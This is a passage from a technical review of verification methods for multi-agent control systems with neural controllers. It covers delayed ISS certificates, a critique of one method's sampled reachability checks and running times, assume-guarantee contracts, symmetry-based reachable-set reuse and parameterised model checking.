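where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number of agents does not appear, so the network has scalable ISS if ε, ψ, α₁, α₂ and τ are the same for every size. The delay leaves the final error bound unchanged but slows the guaranteed convergence. With ε = 0.1, the first term halves within seven steps without a delay and within 42 steps with τ = 5.

*Razumikhin-type ISS Lyapunov function and small gain theorem* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a single function of the whole state, and a network version in which the gains around every loop must multiply to less than 1. It also proves a converse. Under a technical assumption about the initial history, every exponentially ISS delayed system has such a function, provided the maximum may reach further back than the longest delay. The paper applies the theory to a protocol in which network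 nodes compute their shortest distance to a source despite delays, noise and irregular updates.

The sound condition can also make the local query smaller. Leaving terms out of the maximum only makes the condition stricter, so the query needs only the states that enter the agent's dynamics. For a follower, these are its own state, the current state of the vehicle ahead and the one old state that its controller receives. With a disturbance, the query has seven inputs for any τ. The length of the delay does not appear in the query, so one proof covers all delays up to τ, including varying delays.

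The drawback is that the query treats the neighbour's old and current states as unrelated, even if they are only one step apart. In the first example, the coefficients 0.5, 1 and 1 sum to 2.5, so the test fails. If the coupling and its correction both have size 0.2, the sum is 0.9 and the pair is stable for every bounded delay.

### The two-stage check

Zhou and colleagues avoid checking their condition for every possible history by choosing a level R of at least ψD/ε and splitting the check in two. Outside the level set, where some agent's certificate value exceeds R, they check the Razumikhin condition only on histories that the network can reach from a given set of starting histories. Inside, where all values are at most R, they require the row-sum inequality to hold unconditionally. The network should then enter the level set within a computable number of steps and stay there. Both checks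 use grids with Lipschitz margins.

The inside check leaves out the delayed states, although the agent's next state depends on them. If the check covered all possible delayed states, almost no controller could pass. When all agents are currently at their targets and there is no disturbance, the right side is zero, so the controller would have to ignore the contents of old messages.

If it covers only delayed states that are also inside the level set, the two stages together still do not prove stability. Let R = 1 and subtract 1 inside the maximum of the earlier counterexample:

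xᵢ(k+1) = 10·max(0, |xⱼ(k−1)| − 2|xᵢ(k)| − 1)

The next state is zero whenever the delayed state is at most 1, so the inside check passes, and the outside check passes as before. But starting from x(−1) = 2 and x(0) = 0, the next states are 10, 0, 90, 0, 890 and so on. The inside stage also requires a positive margin at the target, which no certificate can have, as explained earlier for learned dynamics models.

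The settings in the experiments do not match the theorem either. The outside stage covers 50 steps, a number that assumes a decay factor of 0.95 per step and p = 1.01. But the formula in the proof gives a factor of at least p^(−1/(τ+1)), which is 0.995 for τ = 1 and 0.998 for τ = 5. With R = 0.15, 50 steps at the assumed rate are enough for starting values up to 1.93. At the formula's rates, the same decrease takes 516 steps for τ = 1 and 1,547 for τ = 5.

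### Running times of four designs

Zhou and colleagues compared four designs with a five-hour limit. The full method checks only reachable histories and reuses certificates between agents with the same local structure, including the same delays. Two others each use one of these ideas, and the fourth uses neither. The table gives times in seconds, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Agents | Full method, τ = 1 | Full method, τ = 5 | Reachability only, τ = 1 | Reachability only, τ = 5 |
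|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 385 | 372 | 4,753 | 4,635 |
| Platoon | 50 | 377 | 380 | timed out | timed out |
| Drones | 10 | 1,114 | 1,243 | 11,295 | 10,868 |
| Drones | 50 | 1,044 | 1,106 | timed out | timed out |
| Microgrid | 6 | 1,998 | 1,970 | 8,931 | 8,853 |
| Microgrid | 50 | 1,999 | 1,961 | timed out | timed out |

The other two designs timed out in every case. For the small networks, reuse made the check 12 times as fast for the platoon, 10 for the drones and 4.5 for the microgrid. Zhou and colleagues attribute the timeouts at 50 agents to the growing dimension, but a running time proportional to the number of agents would also explain them, since five times 4,753 seconds is 6.6 hours, which is over the limit.

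The effect of the delay is harder to explain. Going from τ = 1 to τ = 5 triples the number of state coordinates in each local check, yet the design with reachability became slightly faster in all three networks. The outside grid has a step of 0.05. If each coordinate of a follower's query has a range of only 0.5, the grid has 11 values per coordinate, or about 214 million points for τ = 1 and about 10²⁵ for τ = 5. No computer could evaluate the second grid in six minutes. Unless the reachable ranges were extremely narrow, the experiments cannot have used the full grid that the theorem requires.

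These times are therefore for a procedure that does not prove stability under delays. The simulations separately show how well the controllers tracked their targets, and the table gives the root mean square error for four of the controllers. Predictor feedback uses a model to estimate the current state from delayed data, and compositional ISS is the method of Zhang and colleagues.

| Network and disturbance | Original | Predictor feedback | Compositional ISS | Delay-aware |
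|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, 4 m/s | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Platoon, 7 m/s | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Drones, 0.5 m/s | 34.584 | 34.211 | 34.574 | 34.568 |
| Drones, 3 m/s | 34.712 | 34.317 | 34.704 | 34.698 |
| Microgrid, 0.5 rad/s | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.079 | 0.072 |
| Microgrid, 1 rad/s | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.142 | 0.133 |

The delay-aware controller lowered the platoon's error by 20 to 23 per cent compared with the original controller, and the microgrid's by 3 to 12 per cent. Compositional ISS, which does not account for delays, achieved most of the same gain for the platoon. For the drones, the error fell by at most 0.046 per cent, and predictor feedback did about 1 per cent better. A disturbance six times as large raised the drones' error by less than 0.4 per cent under every controller, so this test is a weak measure of how well any of them handles disturbances.

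### Reachable sets from samples

The outside check is sound only if the set of histories it covers contains every history that can occur. Zhou and colleagues build this set from simulated trajectories, which lie inside the reachable set and can miss its extremes. *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis* (2020) notes that the convex hull of the samples is always an inner approximation of a convex reachable set. Such an approximation can help find violations but cannot rule them out. Enlarging the hull by an amount that depends on a Lipschitz constant and the distance between samples gives an outer approximation. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (2021) likewise needs a smoothness assumption to give guarantees for a finite number of samples.

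Keeping that distance small brings back the dimension problem. The reachable set describes the history of the whole network, which for vehicles with two state variables has 40 coordinates with ten vehicles and τ = 1, and 600 with 50 vehicles and τ = 5. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, prove a worst-case lower bound on the number of random samples needed. Let n be the dimension, R₀ the radius of a ball with the same volume as the starting set, and r the permitted error. Even if the dynamics barely stretch distances, recovering the set with probability 1 − δ can require about

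(R₀/r)ⁿ/2ⁿ⁺¹ · ln(1/(2δ))

samples. For n = 40, an error of a tenth of R₀ and δ = 0.05, this is about 10²⁸. Dynamics that stretch distances raise the number exponentially with the time horizon. Guarantees that a set contains, say, 99.9 per cent of the probability need far fewer samples, but such a set can miss a thin region far from the rest. A follow-up, *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), ties the exponential bound to methods that observe only where trajectories end, so methods that use the equations of motion may avoid it.

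The local check needs only the range of each agent's state at each step, which is easier to estimate than the full set. But a few extreme combinations of starting states can determine that range. Suppose an agent's state at some step is the average of 40 independent starting values between −1 and 1. Its true range is also −1 to 1, but in 30,000 random samples, the number of trajectories in the training data, the largest average would typically be about 0.37.

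The simulations used to compute the reachable sets also contain no disturbances, although scalable ISS concerns the effect of disturbances. Restricting the check to reachable sets can also conflict with transferring the certificate to larger networks. A certificate checked on the reachable histories of 10 vehicles applies to a platoon of 50 only if no vehicle in the longer platoon reaches a history outside those sets. Matching dynamics, neighbours and delays do not guarantee this.

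The sound condition above does not require reachable sets. Suppose the verifier proves that it holds for all local histories with certificate values up to c, and that the next states stay in the agents' boxes. If ψD ≤ εc and the network's initial history is in this checked region, then no agent leaves the region, by the same threshold argument as without delays. The region does not depend on the number of agents, so a longer platoon with the same local structure can use the same check.

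## Contracts, symmetric reachable sets and model checking

The threshold argument that agents stay inside their checked regions assumes that an agent's neighbours stay within a bound and proves that the agent does too. In software verification, this kind of conditional statement is called an assume-guarantee contract. Contracts can divide a proof into parts without comparing Lyapunov functions. Two other methods reduce the number of checks. One shifts a computed set of reachable states to new positions, and the other finds a network size whose verification is enough to verify all larger networks.

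### A contract between two agents

A contract pairs an assumption about an agent's neighbours with a guarantee about the agent itself. Consider

x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂²

x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₁²

Agent 1's contract is that if both agents' current states lie between −1 and 1, its next state x₁⁺ will too. The term 0.5x₁ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and 0.5x₂² lies between 0 and 0.5, so x₁⁺ lies between −0.5 and 1. The same calculation works for agent 2. Each check uses the other agent's interval but not its equation.

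Each assumption depends on the other agent's guarantee, so the contracts alone do not prove that the states stay between −1 and 1. If both agents start at 2, their next three states are 3, 6 and 21, yet both contracts hold because their assumptions are never met. The proof also needs a base case, that both states start between −1 and 1. The bounds then hold at every later step by induction, because the bounds at one step imply the bounds at the next.

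Circular contracts can fail if the assumption and the guarantee concern the same moment. Suppose two controllers copy each other's acceleration within one step, so u₁ = u₂ and u₂ = u₁. Each keeps its acceleration at or below 5 if the other does, but u₁ = u₂ = 100 also satisfies both equations. Induction works only if each guarantee relies on assumptions about earlier steps. Continuous time has no next step. There, one shows instead that no agent can be the first to leave its interval, as Liu and colleagues did for the coupled oscillators.

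The contracts do not prove convergence. From x₁ = x₂ = 1, both agents stay at 1 and never reach their target of 0. The row-sum test with |x₁| and |x₂| correctly rejects this pair on the same intervals, because the gains, 0.5 and 0.5, sum to 1 and leave no margin for ε.

### Replacing an agent under a contract

Suppose a new agent with x₂⁺ = 0.2x₂ + 0.7x₁² replaces agent 2. Its next state lies between −0.2 and 0.9, so it stays within the old interval and agent 1 needs no new check. Contracts therefore prevent the chain of rechecks that a new certificate can cause under the row-sum rule.

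Contracts also make reuse easier, because the neighbours' dynamics and controllers can differ as long as their behaviour stays within the assumed bounds. For example, the platoon barrier from earlier still works behind a vehicle that can brake at 8 m/s², provided that the vehicle's controller never brakes harder than the assumed 5 m/s².

It is hard to find intervals that work for all agents at once. If agent 2's interval in the original pair runs from −1.2 to 1.2, agent 1 needs an interval that reaches 1.44. Agent 2's next state can then reach 1.64, which violates its own guarantee. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) calls choosing assumptions the main challenge of the method and points to learning techniques that build them step by step. In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025)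 automate a related search for inductive invariants (sets of states that no step can leave), working one component at a time.

### Lyapunov functions as contracts

Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give a general algebra for such contracts. They model each agent as a Moore machine, whose output depends only on its current state, while its input affects only the next state. This rules out the circular copying of accelerations above. An agent satisfies its contract under two conditions:

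- an allowed state and an allowed input always lead to an allowed next state;
- an allowed state always produces an allowed output.

The wiring between the agents also has a contract, which requires every agent to receive an allowed input whenever the agents' outputs and the inputs from outside the network are allowed. If the agents and the wiring all satisfy their contracts, the network satisfies its contract too.

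A certified system's contract also holds for a new system if a map sends every trajectory of the new system to a trajectory of the certified one with matching inputs and outputs. The new system's allowed states are those that the map sends to allowed states of the certified system. This is the zero-mismatch case of the transfer between different dynamics described earlier.

For stability, Capucci and Myers replace the allowed sets with sizes. The contract of agent i becomes

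V̇ᵢ ≤ −Vᵢ + λᵢ(Vᵢ) + αᵢ(input) and γᵢ(output) ≤ Vᵢ.

Here αᵢ measures the input and γᵢ the output. The function λᵢ, called slack, is the part of the decay that is already used up, rather than the part still available. The wiring uses up a further part, κ, and the network is stable if enough decay remains after all these parts are subtracted.

In the linear loop from earlier, with couplings of 0.5 and Vᵢ = xᵢ², each agent satisfies V̇ᵢ ≤ −Vᵢ + 0.5Vⱼ. The wiring condition is κ(V₁ + V₂) ≥ 0.5V₂ + 0.5V₁, so κ(s) = 0.5s is enough, and V₁ + V₂ decays at a rate of at least 0.5. With couplings of 2, the same calculation gives κ(s) = 4s, which exceeds the available decay. Contracts for stability thus lead back to the small-gain condition, now as a limit on how much decay the wiring may offset.

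In Capucci and Myers's example of one agent driving another, the printed condition contains the wrong input function. It should require κ(γ₁) ≥ α₂, because the first agent's output is the second agent's input. Even with this correction, the functions may need rescaling. If V̇₂ ≤ −V₂ + 2V₁, the wiring offsets too much of the decay, although one-way influence cannot destabilise this pair. Rescaling V₁ to 4V₁ lowers κ(s) from 2s to 0.5s. Capucci and Myers leave an implementation to future work, so there are no running times to compare.

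### Splitting one neural network into layers

Contracts can also be used to verify a single neural network in parts. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that cuts a deep network between layers into a chain of smaller networks. The property the verifier proves about one part's output becomes the assumption about the next part's input. Data flow in only one direction, so the contracts are not circular and need no induction.

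CoVeNN first computes a guaranteed range for each value that crosses a cut. If these ranges are too wide to prove the property, it looks for tighter ones. Suppose the guaranteed range is −5 to 5 but sampled values lie between −2 and 2. CoVeNN might then use the verifier to try to prove a range of −3 to 3. If the verifier can prove only −4 to 4, CoVeNN uses that range and retries the next part.

Duong and colleagues tested 140 properties of seven image-processing networks, such as the property that small changes to an image do not change its classification. They allowed one hour per property on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

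| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with alpha-beta-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

The largest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. CoVeNN split it into three parts and proved 13 of 20 properties, while neither verifier alone proved any. The smallest network of the same family had 20 layers, and its verification fit in memory without a split. On that network, CoVeNN with NeuralSAT proved as many properties as NeuralSAT alone.

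This method is meant for deep networks, but coupling agents increases the number of inputs. The controllers of Zhou and colleagues have only three layers, so cutting them would save little computation. A cut can even make a certificate harder to verify, because giving x and x⁺ independent ranges discards the relation between them. Separate bounds on V(x) and V(x⁺) had the same effect for the simplified follower. The method would be more useful for a vehicle that uses a deep network to steer from camera images.

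### Shifting and rotating reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state an agent can reach from a given set of starting states. If an outer approximation of it contains no forbidden state, the agent is safe for the time covered. Suppose a tool proves that a drone flying 10 m east stays within 2 m of a straight line. If an identical drone flies 10 m north somewhere else, the tool can rotate and shift the set it computed for the first drone instead of computing another.

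Sibai, Mokhlesi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Safety Verification using Symmetry Transformations*, state when this is valid. Let f(x, p) be the closed-loop dynamics of an agent that follows route segment p. Let g transform states and r transform segments. The condition is

Dg(x)·f(x, p) = f(g(x), r(p)),

where Dg is the derivative of g. It means that moving and then transforming gives the same result as transforming and then moving. The reachable set from the transformed starting states is then exactly the transformed reachable set. A steady wind from the west would break the symmetry under rotation but not under shifts.

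A neural controller must have the same symmetry. For shifts, it is enough that the network receives the agent's position relative to the segment instead of its absolute position. This is not enough for rotations. Suppose a controller sees a target at relative position (a, b) and outputs the velocity (tanh a, tanh b). The speed is 0.76 m/s for a target 1 m to the east and 0.86 m/s for a target 1 m to the north-east, so the reachable set for an eastward flight does not cover a diagonal one, even after rotation. One remedy is to rotate the inputs into the segment's frame and rotate the output back, which makes the controller symmetric whatever its weights are.

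Sibai and colleagues store each computed set in a common frame, with the next waypoint at the origin, and reuse it across segments and agents. Their tests used no neural controllers. For aircraft with four state variables, reuse cut the computation time by 8 per cent for one aircraft and 32 per cent for three. The largest reduction in the reported times is 64 per cent, for three agents with simple linear dynamics, although reuse made the computation slower for a single such agent.

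The agents in these tests do not influence each other. To rule out collisions, the tool compares the reachable sets of every pair of agents at matching times. The reported running times exclude this comparison, which involves 4,950 pairs for 100 agents.

A stored set can also cover an unlimited time if the same situation keeps recurring. Sibai and colleagues give the example of an aircraft on an endless S-shaped path, with an obstacle at the same relative position beside each segment, and conclude that checking one segment is enough. But the path printed in the paper turns both left and right, so the aircraft enters segments from two directions, and one segment is twice as long as the others. Each of these cases needs its own check.

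### Long routes with neural controllers

*SceneChecker* (Sibai, Li and Mitra, 2020) applies the idea to routes with hundreds of segments. The tool merges all segments that are copies of each other and places all their obstacles around a single copy. If the reachable set touches an obstacle, that obstacle may belong to a different segment of the group, so the tool splits the group and starts again. The proof is complete when no reachable set touches an obstacle.

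They tested a quadrotor with six state variables and a neural controller that they had modified to be symmetric under rotation. The baseline is DryVR, which also computed the reachable sets inside SceneChecker. Times are in minutes.

| Route segments | DryVR alone | Merging under shifts | Merging under shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 458 | 46 | 16.7 | 14.0 |
| 520 | 55 | 5.3 | 8.1 |

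Using more symmetry is not always faster. With shifts alone, the tool reduced the 520-segment route to seven groups and needed no splits. Adding rotations reduced it to a single group, but the tool then had to split that group until there were seven.

SceneChecker does not check the symmetry condition, so a wrong map from the user can produce a false proof. Sibai and colleagues checked the condition by hand for their experiments. The results also rely on DryVR's estimate, from simulations, of how quickly nearby trajectories separate, so the guarantee for the neural controllers is statistical rather than formal.

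They leave interacting agents to future work. A contract could extend the method to coupled agents by limiting a neighbour's motion relative to the agent to a fixed range. One would then compute the reachable set for every motion in that range and reuse it wherever the contract holds. Symmetry can also shorten the search for a barrier function. For barriers built from reachable sets, *Leveraging Equivariances and Symmetries in the Control Barrier Function Synthesis* (2025) identifies when symmetric dynamics and constraints lead to a symmetric barrier.

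### Cutoffs for identical agents

Model checking explores the possible behaviours of a system to decide whether a property holds. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Parameterised model checking is instead the problem of deciding whether a property holds for every number of identical agents.

Some systems have a cutoff, a number c such that the property holds for all sizes if and only if it holds for c agents. The five-truck platoon played a similar role for certificates, because it contained every kind of neighbourhood found in a longer one. But a failed check at a cutoff proves that the property does not hold for every size, while longer platoons may still be stable even if no certificate exists for five trucks.

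In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) developed a technique for finding cutoffs in a class of multi-agent systems and added it to the model checker MCMAS. The problem is undecidable in general, and *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) notes that many systems have no cutoff even for basic properties. Where one exists, it may be too large to use. In an example from *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020), one state is reachable only with 16 or more processes, so checks on up to 15 would miss it.

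### Any number of agents with neural components

*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the method to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and then choose an action by explicit rules. An agent's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions performed in the group, regardless of which agents perform each action or how many do.

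This restriction lets one check a property of m agents in a group of any size by keeping those m agents and replacing all the others with a single "zero-one" agent. Its state records only which individual states at least one agent occupies, which is enough because the agents cannot count each other. A property of all possible behaviours holds for every group size if it holds for this abstract system and for exactly m agents. For a property that only some behaviour must satisfy, one finds a number n of real agents that can reproduce the abstract system's behaviour and checks every size from m to n.

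The test case is a game in which agents guard a colony. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. Guarding lowers an agent's health by 2 and resting restores 1, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. A neural network with one input and two hidden layers of four units determines whether an agent volunteers, and a volunteer may still rest.

Kouvaros and colleagues asked whether two given agents can both survive for k steps. For k = 2, they can in a group of any size. For k from 3 to 5, they can in every group of three or more, but not alone. Under the rules, two agents can take turns guarding for two steps, after which both have a health of 2 and guarding again would kill either of them. With three agents, each can guard once and rest twice, which restores the 2 health points it loses by guarding.

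They also asked whether the agents survive in every possible course of the game. This property fails after one step, because all volunteers may choose to rest. The experiment therefore proved only that the trained agents can survive, not that they always do.

The method can handle any number of agents, but only for properties that cover a fixed number of steps, because verification over unlimited time is undecidable for agents with neural components. Checking time also rises steeply with the number of steps. Checking three agents took 0.3 seconds for three steps and 133 seconds for five, while checking six agents exceeded the one-hour limit at four steps. The method also cannot represent a platoon directly, since each follower reacts to one particular vehicle.

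### How the methods compare with certificates

| Method | Property proved | Time | Agents | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov and barrier certificates | convergence or safety | unlimited | may differ; reuse needs matching local structure | limited by gains for convergence |
| Interval contracts | states stay within bounds | unlimited | may differ if they keep the bounds | any that the bounds allow |
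| Symmetric reachable sets | no contact with obstacles or other agents | limited, unless situations recur | same dynamics and a symmetric controller | none |
| Parameterised model checking with neural agents | what must or can happen within k steps | limited | identical, in any number | through the set of actions in the group |

Contracts are the easiest of these to combine with certificates, because they can guarantee that agents stay inside the region where a certificate is valid. Suppose both states in the pair from the start of this section begin between −0.8 and 0.8. Their next states have absolute values of at most 0.4 + 0.32 = 0.72, so the agents never leave that interval. Inside it, 0.5xⱼ² is at most 0.4|xⱼ|, so the row-sum gains are 0.5 and 0.4. Their sum is 0.9, which is less than 1, so both agents provably converge to their target.
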